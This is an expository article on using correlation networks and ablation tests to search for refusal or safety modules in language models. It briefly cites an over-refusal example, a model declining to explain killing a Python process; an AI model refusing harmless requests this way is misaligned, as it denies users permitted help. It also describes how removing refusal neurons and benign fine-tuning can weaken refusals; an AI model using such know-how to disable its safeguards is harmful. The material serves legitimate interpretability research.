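# Correlation networks and the search for safety modules in language models

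## What it would mean to locate a safety module

A correlation network is a graph built from repeated measurements. Each node stands for a measured quantity, and an edge between two nodes records how closely their values rise and fall together. Biologists used these networks to group genes, and researchers have since applied them to large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a language model, the nodes are small internal components, measured while the model runs on many prompts. A densely linked group of components may be a working part of the model.

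Developers train chat models to decline some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. One hope is that a compact group of components inside the model produces this behaviour, and that a correlation network could identify the group. Judging whether this is true requires knowing something about the components and about what counts as evidence that a group of them does a particular job.

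### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as a shared channel between components. If h is the stream on entering a layer, and one ignores a rescaling step, the layer does this:

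h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Later components take their input from a total that includes the outputs of earlier ones, so a component in layer 3 can affect one in layer 20 without a direct connection between them.

Attention moves information between positions in the text. Each attention head weights the vectors at the current and earlier positions by their relevance to the current one and adds a mixture of them to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. A neuron is one channel of the long list in the middle, and its activation is the number in that channel for a given token of a given prompt. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer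 on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of the whole block as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(h) = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

Here n₁ is the first neuron's activation and w₁ is its vector, fixed during training. If n₁ is 3, the neuron adds three times w₁ to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. A neuron whose vector raises the score of "sorry" therefore makes an apology more likely whenever its activation is positive.

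Weights are fixed once training ends, while activations change with every token. Some studies intervene on weights, usually treating the weight row as the unit. A weight row is the row of a matrix that produces a single output number. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) call these rows "neurons" in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, which can be confusing because only some of them correspond to MLP neurons. A row that feeds an MLP neuron corresponds to that neuron. Rows of the attention matrices do not, and a row of the MLP's final matrix combines contributions from every neuron in the block to produce one number of the block's output.

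The last quantity needed is the gradient, which measures how much an output would change if an activation or a weight changed slightly. The output might be the score of a word that opens a refusal. Multiplying a neuron's activation by its gradient gives a rough estimate of the neuron's influence on that score. For example, if the activation is 2 and the gradient is 0.5, setting the activation to zero should lower the score by about 1. The estimate takes little compute because one backward pass through the model yields the gradients for all neurons. However, it is based on the effect of small changes. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, warn that gradients can misstate a component's importance in a highly nonlinear model, because the effect of a small change may not scale up to the effect of removal.

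### Recognising harm and refusing

"Safety" covers at least two things that a group of neurons might do. Consider the prompt "How can I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a running computer program. *XSTest* (2023), a collection of harmless prompts that cautious models may wrongly refuse, includes questions of this kind because "kill" has a violent meaning in other contexts. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) gives a sample refusal of the same question: "Killing a Python process is not something I can assist with."

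A model can arrive at that answer in two ways. Harm recognition, the internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests, may have failed, so that the model's internal state registered the request as harmful. Or the state may have registered the request as harmless and the error was in refusal, the act of declining, perhaps because a familiar phrase triggered the habit of apologising. It is impossible to tell from the reply alone which of the two went wrong.

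The same ambiguity affects the search for components. If an experimenter compares harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmless prompts that it answers, harm and refusal change together, so a neuron that differs between the two sets could be tracking either one, or something else such as violent vocabulary. Harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful requests that it answers help separate these possibilities. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, sort prompts into all four combinations and conclude that the models they studied represent harmfulness and refusal separately. They also append the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to the prompt, so that a harmful request calls for an affirmative reply and a harmless one for "No". This reverses the usual link between harm and declining, so an experimenter can alter the model's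 internal state and see whether its judgment of harm or its tendency to refuse has changed.

### Why anyone would want the location

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring a model for signs of dangerous behaviour and editing its internal mechanisms among the goals of the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks. An auditor who knew which components a model uses to recognise harm could read them while the model runs and flag a request that registers as harmful, even when the model has started to answer it.

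A developer might want to train only the components that matter for safety. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) tests this on models that take images as well as text, updating only the neurons that an earlier step picked out as safety neurons. It compares this with training an equal share of random neurons from the same layers.

Companies routinely fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a smaller dataset to suit it to some task. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews evidence that this can weaken refusals even when the new data are innocuous. A filter for toxic text offers little protection against such data. The datasets in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) contain no harmful content and no examples of refusal. An engineer who knew which components control refusal could compare them before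 and after fine-tuning, and perhaps notice the damage before users do.

Without such knowledge, engineers measure safety from the outside, most often by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test prompts that receive a harmful answer. A judge, which may be a person, another language model or a search for set phrases, decides which answers count as harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that rates from different studies often cannot be compared because the judges, the prompts and the number of attempts per prompt differ. The choice of judge matters a good deal when researchers remove neurons. If the removal leaves the model producing gibberish, a judge that searches for apologies finds none and records a successful attack, while a judge that looks for usable harmful content records a safe answer. The rate also does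 not measure how a model responds to harmless requests, so a model that refuses everything gets the best possible score of zero.

Barez and colleagues caution that identifying a mechanism, even with its causal role confirmed, does not guarantee reliable control of the behaviour, so locating a safety module might not be enough to control it reliably.

### Modules and functional units

A module is a densely linked group that an algorithm finds in a network, regardless of what the group does. A functional unit is a group of components that intervention shows to carry out a particular behaviour. Much of the difficulty in this subject comes from assuming that a module is a functional unit.

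Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposition, description and validation. A correlation network performs decomposition by proposing a way to divide the model into pieces. Calling one of the pieces a safety module is description, a hypothesis that someone forms after looking at the prompts on which its neurons are active. Neither step changes anything inside the model. Twenty neurons might become more active together on every harmful prompt in a dataset because all of those prompts mention weapons. The correlations would be real, but the module would have nothing to do with refusing.

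Groups are attractive partly because single neurons are awkward units of analysis. One neuron often responds to several concepts with no obvious connection, a property known as polysemanticity, and Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers. But a group of polysemantic neurons has the same problem. Its members may share one role while each has many others, so removing the group would disrupt much more than the shared role.

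### Ablation and patching

Validating a candidate module requires changing its activations. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt, overwrites the activations of the chosen group partway through, finishes the computation, and compares the output with that of an unmodified run. Choosing the replacement values is difficult.

Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, but zero has no special meaning for an activation, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Take a neuron whose activation stays between 4 and 6 on all ordinary text. The later layers were trained with roughly five times that neuron's vector always present in the stream. Setting the neuron to zero gives them an input unlike any in training, so nothing has made their response to it sensible. If refusals then disappear, the neuron may have carried the signal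 to refuse, or the change may have disrupted something else that refusal depends on. Li and Janson separate these effects into deletion, the loss of information that the component supplied, and spoofing, the false or contradictory information that the replacement value introduces. They search for the constant that harms performance least, reasoning that any extra harm from another constant must come from spoofing.

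Mean ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its average over a set of prompts, which would be about 5 in the example. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this deletes information that varies across those prompts and preserves information that doesn't. An average over harmful prompts alone would leave the signal "this request is harmful" largely in place, because they all share it, so an experimenter looking for harm recognition needs to average over both harmful and harmless prompts. The mean can also be unnatural, since a neuron that is always at either 0 or 10 is never at 5.

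Activation patching replaces the activations of chosen components with those the same components had in another run. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which share a language and sentence form but name different landmarks. If copying a component's activations from the second run into the first changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", that component carries the identity of the landmark. For refusal, one might pair the question about the Python process with "How can I kill my neighbour?" The method detects only what differs between the two prompts, so if they also differ in ways unrelated to refusal, it will pick out components that respond to those differences.

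When the second run uses a randomly drawn prompt, the procedure is known as resample ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls it probably the most principled option, because every inserted value is one the model produces naturally, though the experimenter has to average the effects over many draws. Some risk of spoofing remains, since a natural value can still be inconsistent with the rest of the run it is inserted into.

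### Five tests

A claim that some group is the functional unit for refusal can fail in five ways, and each has its own test.

The test of necessity is whether refusal collapses when the experimenter removes the group. Barez and colleagues score necessity as one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before. If a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts before the ablation and 18 after it, the score is 1 − 18/90, or 0.8. A low score means that the model can refuse without the group. The group may still have contributed before it was removed, because networks can hold backup components that take over when the usual ones fail. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, where either of two components is enough, so removing one changes nothing.

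The sufficiency test measures how much refusal remains when the experimenter keeps the group and removes comparable components. If 63 of the 90 refusals survive, the score is 0.7. Failure suggests that the group is one part of a larger mechanism, as in an AND gate, where two components must both work. Each study needs to define which components are comparable. An experimenter who keeps a set of MLP neurons and ablates the other MLP neurons normally leaves attention running, so the result is sufficiency given intact attention. Many studies use the same name for a different test, in which they patch a group's activations from a refused prompt into a run that would not otherwise end in refusal. A group in a late layer can pass this test merely by relaying what earlier layers computed. A group can also pass the necessity test and fail the sufficiency test, or the reverse.

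Specificity is the requirement that harmless abilities survive. After the ablation the model should still write fluent text, do arithmetic and answer the question about the Python process. If it cannot, the group supports something general, and the loss of refusals is a side effect of breaking the model. (Eswar and colleagues use "specific" for a result that random rows in the same layers fail to reproduce, which is a separate matter.)

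A matched control is a random group of neurons with the same size and the same spread over layers as the group under test. For a module with 40 neurons in layer 12 and 10 in layer 20, the experimenter draws 40 other neurons from layer 12 and 10 from layer 20, ablates them, and repeats the draw several times. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) match their random neurons by layer in this way in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*. If ablating the random groups damages refusal as much as ablating the module does, the effect comes from how many neurons were removed, or from which layers, and not from which particular neurons they were. The control also partly addresses the worry about zeroing, because zeroing the random group causes the same kind of disruption. The match is imperfect, though, because neurons selected for being active on harmful prompts are compared with random neurons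 that may be inactive on those prompts, and zeroing an inactive neuron does nothing.

Repeatability on new data has two parts. First, the effect of the ablation should hold on harmful prompts that were not used to find the group, including paraphrases and kinds of harm absent from the original set. If it does not, the group is tied to the wording or topics of one dataset. Second, the algorithm should find much the same group when rerun on a fresh sample of prompts or with a different random seed. If the membership changes between runs but each version passes the other tests, the model is probably redundant, meaning that many different groups can serve the same function and no single one is the safety module. Stable membership does not by itself show that a group matters for safety, since an algorithm can return the same irrelevant neurons every time.

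## How a correlation network over neurons or weights is built

A well-documented method for building correlation networks comes from genetics. Biologists measure how active thousands of genes are in a set of tissue samples, then look for genes whose activity rises and falls together. *WGCNA* (Langfelder and Horvath, 2008) presents software for the whole procedure, called weighted gene co-expression network analysis. The arithmetic is not specific to genes, so the same steps can turn a table of activations into modules, with neurons in place of genes and prompts in place of tissue samples.

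### From activations to links

The table has one row per prompt and one column per neuron. A neuron has a separate activation at every token, so the analyst must first choose one number per prompt, such as the activation at the final token or the average over all tokens. An extra column, the trait, records an outcome for each prompt, in this case 1 if the model refused and 0 if it answered.

The first calculation is the Pearson correlation between every pair of neurons:

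r_ij = Σ(x_i − x̄_i)(x_j − x̄_j) / √[Σ(x_i − x̄_i)² · Σ(x_j − x̄_j)²]

Here x_i is neuron i's activation on a prompt, x̄_i is its average over all prompts, and each sum runs over the prompts. The correlation is 1 if the two activations rise and fall in perfect proportion, −1 if one falls in proportion as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Because the division removes differences of scale, a neuron that varies between 0 and 0.1 can correlate perfectly with one that varies between 0 and 10, although it may have far less effect on the output.

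Almost every pair has some correlation, so the analyst has to decide how much correlation makes a link. A hard threshold draws a link wherever |r| exceeds a cutoff such as 0.8, which treats 0.81 and 0.99 as equal and 0.79 as nothing. Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction to correlation networks*, call thresholding probably the most widespread method in the field and review several problems with it. WGCNA's usual answer is a soft threshold, which keeps every pair and sets the strength of the link, called the adjacency, to

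a_ij = |r_ij|^β

With β = 6, correlations of 0.8 and 0.4 become link strengths of 0.262 and 0.004, so a twofold difference in correlation becomes a 64-fold difference in link strength. The software can help choose β by finding a value at which the network is roughly scale-free, meaning that a few nodes have many strong links, most have few, and the distribution of links across nodes forms a straight line on logarithmic axes. It is unclear why a transformer's neurons should form such a network.

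Another option is to fix the number of links per unit. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measures 4,096 units over 1,000 samples and keeps the 20 strongest correlations of each unit. This leaves no unit isolated, but even a unit whose strongest correlation is 0.1 gets 20 links.

The absolute value in the adjacency formula discards the sign of the correlation, so two neurons that always move in opposite directions get the strongest possible link. A signed network replaces |r| with (1 + r)/2, which reduces that link to zero. Unrelated neurons, with r = 0, get a value of 0.5 before the power is applied, so a signed network needs a higher power to weaken their links. *Signed weighted gene co-expression network analysis of transcriptional regulation* (Mason, Fan and colleagues, 2009) uses a default power of 12, which reduces 0.5 to about 0.0002.

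Mason and colleagues found different modules in mouse embryonic stem cells depending on whether they used a signed or an unsigned network. A large module in the unsigned network mixed genes that became more active when experimenters suppressed a master regulator gene with genes that became less active. The signed network separated the two groups. It also yielded a small module of genes that help keep stem cells unspecialised, which no division of the unsigned network would have recovered.

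For refusal, a signed network would likewise separate neurons whose activations rise when the model refuses from neurons whose activations fall. But the sign means less for many neurons than it does for genes. In Llama and many other recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which can freely be positive or negative. Reversing the sign of both the weights that produce that number and the neuron's output vector would leave the model's behavior unchanged, but it would flip the sign of every correlation involving that neuron. A signed network of these activations therefore depends partly on which signs training happened to produce.

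### From links to modules

Individual correlations are noisy, so WGCNA also considers which other neurons a pair has in common. It does this with the topological overlap, which *Gene connectivity, function, and sequence conservation* defines for weighted networks as

TOM_ij = (Σ_u a_iu a_uj + a_ij) / (min(k_i, k_j) + 1 − a_ij)

The sum runs over every neuron u other than i and j, and k_i is the total strength of neuron i's links. In *Gene network interconnectedness and the generalized topological overlap measure*, Yip and Horvath (2007) interpret the result as a measure of agreement between the two nodes' neighbourhoods. In a network where every link has strength 0 or 1, for example, two linked neurons that share three other neighbours, and have no more, get an overlap of (3 + 1)/(4 + 1 − 1) = 1. If they have three other neighbours each but share none, the overlap falls to 1/4. Two neurons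 with no direct link whose only neighbours are the same three neurons get 3/4, so two neurons can end up in the same group even when their correlation is weak.

Subtracting the overlap from 1 gives a distance, which hierarchical clustering uses to group the neurons. Each neuron starts in its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose members are closest on average. The merges form a tree, with similar neurons on the same branch. Cutting the tree turns its branches into modules, and neurons that do not clearly belong to a branch remain unassigned.

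The simplest method cuts the whole tree at one height, while others adapt the cut to the shape of each branch. Lower cuts give more modules, which are smaller and tighter. Langfelder and Horvath say that how best to cut the tree is an open research question. They recommend checking how stable the clusters are, since a module may reflect noise.

### Relating a module to refusal

A module may contain hundreds of neurons, so the analyst summarises it with one number per prompt, called the module eigengene. This is the first principal component of the neurons' standardised activations, a weighted average with weights chosen to capture as much of their joint variation as a single number can. The analyst then correlates the eigengene with the trait. If the eigengene is high on most refused prompts and low on most answered ones, the module is a candidate for a role in refusal.

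Testing modules instead of single neurons produces fewer chance findings. Mason and colleagues describe a stem-cell dataset in which more than 6,200 genes differed strongly between two conditions, far too many to follow up. Their network analysis grouped the same data into eight large modules.

The analyst can also correlate the eigengene with a second trait, whether the request was harmful. Separating this trait from refusal requires both harmful and harmless prompts, with some of each refused and some answered, as in the four-way sorting that Zhao and colleagues use. A module that tracks harm should have a high eigengene on harmful requests whether or not the model refuses them.

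A neuron's correlation with the eigengene is called its module membership, a graded measure of how well the neuron fits the module. Mason and colleagues point out that module membership can also be calculated for genes outside the original network. For a language model, an analyst could build the network from a sample of neurons and then look for further members among the rest.

### Leiden and independent component analysis

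Another way to find groups is to define a score for any division of the network and search for the division with the highest score. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, proposed a simple score called the constant Potts model. In one common notation it is

H = Σ_c [e_c − γ n_c(n_c − 1)/2]

For each group c, e_c is the total strength of the links inside it and n_c is its number of members. The score adds the strength of each internal link and subtracts γ for every pair of members. Suppose two groups of ten neurons each have five links of strength 1 between them. Merging the groups adds 5 to the score and subtracts 100γ for the 100 new pairs, so it raises the score only if γ is below 0.05. The parameter γ is called the resolution, and higher values give smaller, denser groups.

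A more popular score, modularity, compares the number of links inside a group with the number expected by chance. The expected number depends on the size of the whole network, so enlarging the network can cause groups to merge even if they haven't changed. For example, take a ring of groups, each with five fully interlinked nodes and a single link to the next group. According to the formula in Traag et al., merging neighbouring groups raises modularity once the ring has more than 22 groups. A small module for refusal could be merged into a larger one in the same way, because the model has many other neurons. The constant Potts model does not have this problem.

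The Leiden algorithm searches for a high-scoring division under either score. It moves individual nodes between groups while the score improves, checks whether the resulting groups should split, then treats each group as a single node and repeats. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2019), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, designed it to fix a fault in an older algorithm, Louvain, which lacks the splitting step. In their tests, up to 16% of Louvain's groups were disconnected, meaning that some members could reach others only through nodes outside the group. Leiden guarantees connected groups, but it makes some choices at random, so two runs can give different divisions.

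In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) applied Leiden to Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion weights. They ran it at six resolutions and pooled the groups, reasoning that no single resolution suits every mechanism. A neuron can therefore appear in several of the pooled groups, but each run assigns it to only one, even if it takes part in two mechanisms.

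Independent component analysis allows overlap from the start. It treats the activations X as mixtures of a smaller number of hidden signals S:

X = AS

The matrix A records how strongly each neuron follows each signal. The algorithm looks for signals that are as statistically independent as possible. Neurons with large weights on one signal form a group, and a neuron with large weights on two signals belongs to both groups. Neuroscientists use the method to find brain regions that are active together. *FNF* (2026) uses a variant to judge whether two language models belong to the same family.

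In independent component analysis, the analyst has to choose the number of components and the weight above which a neuron counts as a member of one. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, treated the output channels of the MLP block, not the hidden ones, as neurons. They extracted ten reference groups of neurons per model and looked for similar groups in fresh samples of text. They found many matches in the small model GPT-2 and hardly any in ChatGLM3-6B, and suggest that larger models need more than ten components. The method also assumes that the components are independent, but harm recognition and refusal tend to occur on the same prompts, so the algorithm may not separate them.

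### What an edge can measure

The edges described so far measure co-activation, which depends on when two neurons are active, not on how they affect the output. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, distinguish upstream similarity (how similarly two units respond to inputs) from downstream similarity (how similarly they affect outputs).

Two neurons can be similar upstream, in what activates them, but very different downstream, in how they affect the output. For example, both might be active on requests about weapons, while one raises the score of "sorry" and the other raises the scores of words about guns. The reverse can also happen. One neuron might be active on requests about weapons and another on requests about fraud, while both raise the score of "sorry". Their activations may hardly correlate, so a co-activation network could put them in different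 modules, although both help to produce refusals.

Lange and colleagues tested whether the distinction between upstream and downstream measures matters in practice, using 249 small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Their upstream measures were the covariance of two units' activations and the similarity of the units' sensitivity to changes in the input. Their downstream measures were the similarity of the units' effects on the last layer and a second derivative of the loss, which shows how much the effect of changing one unit depends on the other. The upstream measures mostly agreed with each other about which units belonged together, as did the downstream measures, but the two groups agreed little with each other. These networks had only 64 units in each hidden layer and no attention, so the gap could be quite different in a language model. Still, the result weakens the assumption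 that neurons that respond alike also have similar effects.

A co-gradient edge is a downstream measure. The analyst fills the table with gradients of some output, such as the score of a word that opens a refusal, and correlates those. For an MLP neuron the gradient is

g_i = w_i · G

where w_i is the neuron's output vector and G is the gradient of the score with respect to the output of the whole MLP block. At a given token, G is the same for every neuron in the layer. Two neurons in one layer with identical output vectors therefore have perfectly correlated gradients, even if one of them is never active on a harmful prompt. A co-gradient module can include neurons that would contribute to refusal if they were active but in fact never are.

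Co-attribution combines the two kinds of information. Shilov and colleagues multiply each neuron's activation at the final token by the gradient of the log probability of the model's most likely next token, and take the absolute value. They keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, then link neurons that appear on this list together more often than their individual frequencies would predict. The arbitrary signs of Llama's neurons don't affect the product, because flipping a neuron's sign flips both its activation and its gradient.

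They compared this score with alternatives by counting the test prompts on which at least one group passed their tests of necessity and sufficiency. The share was 9.94% for activation times gradient, 6.31% for gradients alone, 2.72% for the size of the activation alone and 2.91% for groups with shuffled membership, so activation alone did no better than shuffling. The comparison somewhat favours gradients, because they are computed from the next-token prediction and the tests measure changes in that same prediction. It also used the size of neurons' activations, not the correlations between them, so it does not directly test a network built the WGCNA way. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that co-activation alone will find groups with a causal role.

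### Responses to a change in the data

Weights are the same for every prompt, so an analyst cannot correlate their values across prompts but can correlate their gradients, which vary with the prompt.

Another option is the susceptibility, which *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts from physics. A material's magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly it responds to an outside magnetic field. In a language model, the susceptibility measures how strongly one set of weights, such as an attention head, responds to a small change in the mix of training data, such as a little more computer code.

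Retraining the model for every such change would be very expensive. Baker and colleagues show that the response equals a covariance, which they can estimate without retraining:

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

They sample many slightly altered versions of the trained weights, favouring versions with low overall loss. L is the overall loss of an altered version, ℓ is its loss on one continuation of a text, and φ is the increase in overall loss from altering the chosen component. They interpret a negative susceptibility as a sign that the component helps predict the continuation, and a positive one as a sign that it hinders that prediction.

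Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, calculate susceptibilities for the 16 attention heads of a model with 3 million weights. Each continuation gets one number per head, which gives a table like the one for WGCNA, with continuations in place of prompts and heads in place of neurons. They cite gene modules as their precedent and call the logic "guilt-by-association", meaning that components which respond together to changes in the data are likely to share a function.

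All the heads can share most of the variation in such a table. In the same kind of model, Baker and colleagues found that a single principal component explained 95% of the variance among the eight heads of the first layer and 99% in the second. Typical correlations between heads must then be around 0.95 or higher. Since 0.95⁶ is still 0.74, WGCNA with β = 6 would probably put all the heads of a layer in one module. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Towards Spectroscopy* by subtracting each row's average before they look for groups.

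Gordon and colleagues group the rows of the table instead of its columns. Their nodes are 780,000 token sequences, linked when they produce similar responses in the model. The resulting 510 clusters are kinds of text, such as decimal points inside numbers. To look for a refusal module this way, a researcher would have to group the components and use a chat model that refuses requests. All three studies use small models trained to predict ordinary text.

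### The problem of scale

Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, for a total of 458,752 neurons and about 10¹¹ pairs. By comparison, the stem-cell networks of Mason and colleagues had about 17,000 genes. Storing one four-byte number per pair of neurons would take about 420 gigabytes. Computation grows even faster than storage. According to Langfelder and Horvath, a standard analysis scales with the cube of the number of nodes, so ten times as many neurons require a thousand times as much work.

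Comparing so many pairs also produces some strong correlations by chance. Even if all the neurons were independent and had bell-shaped activation distributions, the largest of 10¹¹ correlations would be about 0.6 over 100 prompts and about 0.2 over 1,000.

WGCNA can reduce the work by sorting nodes into rough blocks, building a network within each block, and merging modules from different blocks if their eigengenes are highly correlated. Langfelder and Horvath estimated in 2008 that a standard computer could handle 50,000 genes in blocks of 7,000. Layers are the obvious blocks in a transformer, but building a separate network for each layer omits every link between neurons in different layers, which is 97% of the pairs in Llama-3.1-8B.

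Shilov and colleagues avoid the full table by keeping only the top five neurons in each of 30 layers. Each prompt contributes 150 neurons and about 11,000 pairs, and the graph includes only pairs that occur together at least five times. This makes it feasible to process ten million prompts, but a neuron that makes many small contributions and never reaches the top five is left out of the graph.

If the network is built only from the neurons that correlate most strongly with refusal, nearly every module will correlate with refusal because of how its members were chosen. Filtering this way makes the problem smaller, but comparing the modules with the trait would then reveal very little.

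Calculating correlations between all pairs of single weights is infeasible, since 8 billion weights form about 3 × 10¹⁹ pairs. The nodes have to be larger units, such as weight rows, attention heads or other blocks. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, which form only about 524,000 pairs. But a head with several roles is a single node, so no clustering method can separate the part that matters for refusal from the rest.

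### The analyst's choices

One early choice is which token positions to record activations from. Shilov and colleagues use only the final token and acknowledge that this misses mechanisms spread over several positions. In "2+5=", some neurons might process the numbers at earlier positions while others do the addition at the end, and a table of final-token activations would capture only the addition. Refusal could work similarly, with some neurons active at a dangerous word early in the request and others active just before the reply. Averaging over all tokens would include both sets, but it would dilute the signal from a neuron active on only one word of a long prompt.

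Changing the mix of prompts can create or remove a link between neurons even if the model stays the same. Suppose two neurons are each 2 units more active, on average, on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. If half the prompts are harmful, the correlation between the neurons is 0.5. If 5% are harmful, it is 0.16, and if all of them are harmful, it is zero. Finding neurons that respond to harm therefore requires plenty of both kinds of prompt. Shilov and colleagues drew most of their prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, which give a model little reason to refuse, so the lack of a refusal group in their results would be weak evidence that none exists.

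The threshold then determines which links are kept, and the resolution determines how finely the algorithm divides the network. Three token positions, two mixes of prompts, four values of β and six resolutions give 144 possible networks for one model. Searching all of them for the module that best tracks refusal is likely to find one that scores well by luck, so the analyst should make these choices on one set of prompts and measure the result on another. Shilov and colleagues checked their resolutions this way. Of all possible sets of six resolutions from a list of 14, the same set performed best on both the prompts used to build the groups and the held-out prompts.

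## Why neurons that vary together may not work together

An edge in a co-activation network shows that two neurons vary together, but not why. *Connectivity Inference from Neural Recording Data* (2017), which covers methods for mapping connections between brain cells, notes that correlation does not show which cell influences the other, does not separate direct connections from indirect ones, and handles inputs from outside the network poorly.

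The MLP neurons in a transformer layer compute their activations in parallel from the same residual stream, so on a given text none of them can affect another. Apart from chance, any correlation between them must come from something earlier in the model or in the prompt that affects both. *Statistical Perspective on Functional and Causal Neural Connectomics* (2021) calls an association between two neurons spurious when neither influences the other and a third neuron drives both. By that standard, every edge between neurons in the same layer is spurious. Two neurons with a common input may still help produce the same output, but showing that requires other evidence.

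### The same graph with different output weights

Take three neurons in one layer and let a refusal score be their weighted sum:

R = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃

Each w is a single number here, the amount that one unit of activation adds to the score. Suppose that neurons 1 and 2 always have equal activations and neuron 3 varies independently of them. The graph links 1 with 2 and leaves 3 alone. If the output weights are 1, 1 and 0, the linked pair produces the entire score. If they are 0, 0 and 1, the pair contributes nothing and neuron 3 produces all of it. The graph within the layer is identical in both cases, because activations depend on the text, the earlier layers and the layer's input weights, and not on its output weights. (Edges to later layers could change, since those layers read the output.)

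If the three neurons have output weights of 1, −1 and 0, the two linked neurons cancel each other out. Ablating both leaves the score unchanged, but ablating only one changes it. An analyst who tested only the whole module would wrongly conclude that none of its neurons affect the score.

Conversely, two networks can compute the same function but have different graphs. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent inputs with equal variance. In one network, the hidden neurons are x₁ and x₂, and the output adds them. In another, the hidden neurons are x₁ and x₁ + x₂, and the output copies the second neuron. Both networks return x₁ + x₂, but the correlation between the hidden neurons is 0 in the first network and 0.71 in the second.

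These toy networks are linear, and training does not choose weights arbitrarily. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) studied how far training restricts the choice of weights, by analyzing two-layer linear networks mathematically and simulating nonlinear ones. They found that two networks can have similar activations or similar functions without having both. Robustness to noise in the weights ties the activations to the task, but good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not. If training makes language models robust to noise in their weights, their activations should be a better guide to function than the toy networks suggest. In the digit-recognition networks of Lange and colleagues, however, training only slightly narrowed the gap between groups based on how units respond and groups based on what those units affect.

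### Mixed prompts

How strongly a mix of harmful and harmless prompts links otherwise independent neurons depends on how far their activations differ between the two classes. Suppose that two neurons vary independently within each class of prompt, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that each is d units more active on average on harmful prompts. If half the prompts are harmful, both neurons average d/2 above their overall means on harmful prompts and d/2 below them on harmless ones. In either class the product of those two deviations is d²/4, which is therefore the covariance. Each neuron's variance is 1 + d²/4, so the correlation is

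r = (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4)

This gives 0.5 for d = 2 and 0.8 for d = 4. If a share p of the prompts is harmful, p(1 − p)d² replaces d²/4.

A module of such neurons can look convincing. With d = 2, the average activation of 25 of them correlates at 0.98 with the label "harmful", although all they have in common is that each responds to something about harmful prompts. Ranking single neurons by the difference in their average activation between classes would have found the same ones without a network.

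Mixing classes can even turn a negative correlation into a positive one. If the two neurons have a correlation of ρ within each class, their overall correlation is (ρ + d²/4)/(1 + d²/4). For ρ = −0.5 and d = 2, this is 0.25, so two neurons that tend to move in opposite directions within each class get a positive link.

Co-attribution has the same weakness. Suppose a tenth of all prompts are recipes, and two neurons are each among the most influential on half the recipes, independently of each other, and on no other prompts. Each neuron appears on 5% of all prompts, so if the two were unrelated, they should appear together on 0.25%. They actually appear together on 2.5%, ten times as many. Shilov and colleagues correct for how often each neuron appears, but that does not remove this kind of link.

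Researchers in other fields know this problem well. Masuda and colleagues note that two genes can vary together because the people sampled differ in age or live at different temperatures, and differences in the mix of cell types between tissue samples have a similar effect. In brain research, the usual cause is a task that activates two regions at once. Cole, Ito and colleagues (2019), in *Task activations produce spurious but systematic inflation of task functional connectivity estimates*, simulated 300 brain regions, 100 of which had no connection to the other 200. They stimulated some regions in both groups at the same time and then simulated a brain scan. About 40% of the links between the two groups were statistically significant, when chance would give 1%. Most of this came from the slow blood response that scanners measure, and without it the rate was 2%. Language models have no counterpart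 to that response. Their simplest simulation is closer to the case of mixed prompts. Two nearly unrelated signals became strongly correlated when both received the same boost during task periods, and the correlation disappeared when the analysis covered only those periods.

The equivalent remedy for prompts is to calculate correlations within each class, or to subtract each class's average first. This sets d to zero in the formula, and the correlation between the two independent neurons returns to zero. But this only works if the classes are narrow enough. If half the harmful prompts concern weapons and half concern fraud, two otherwise independent neurons that are each 2 units more active on the weapons prompts will have a correlation of 0.5 within the harmful class.

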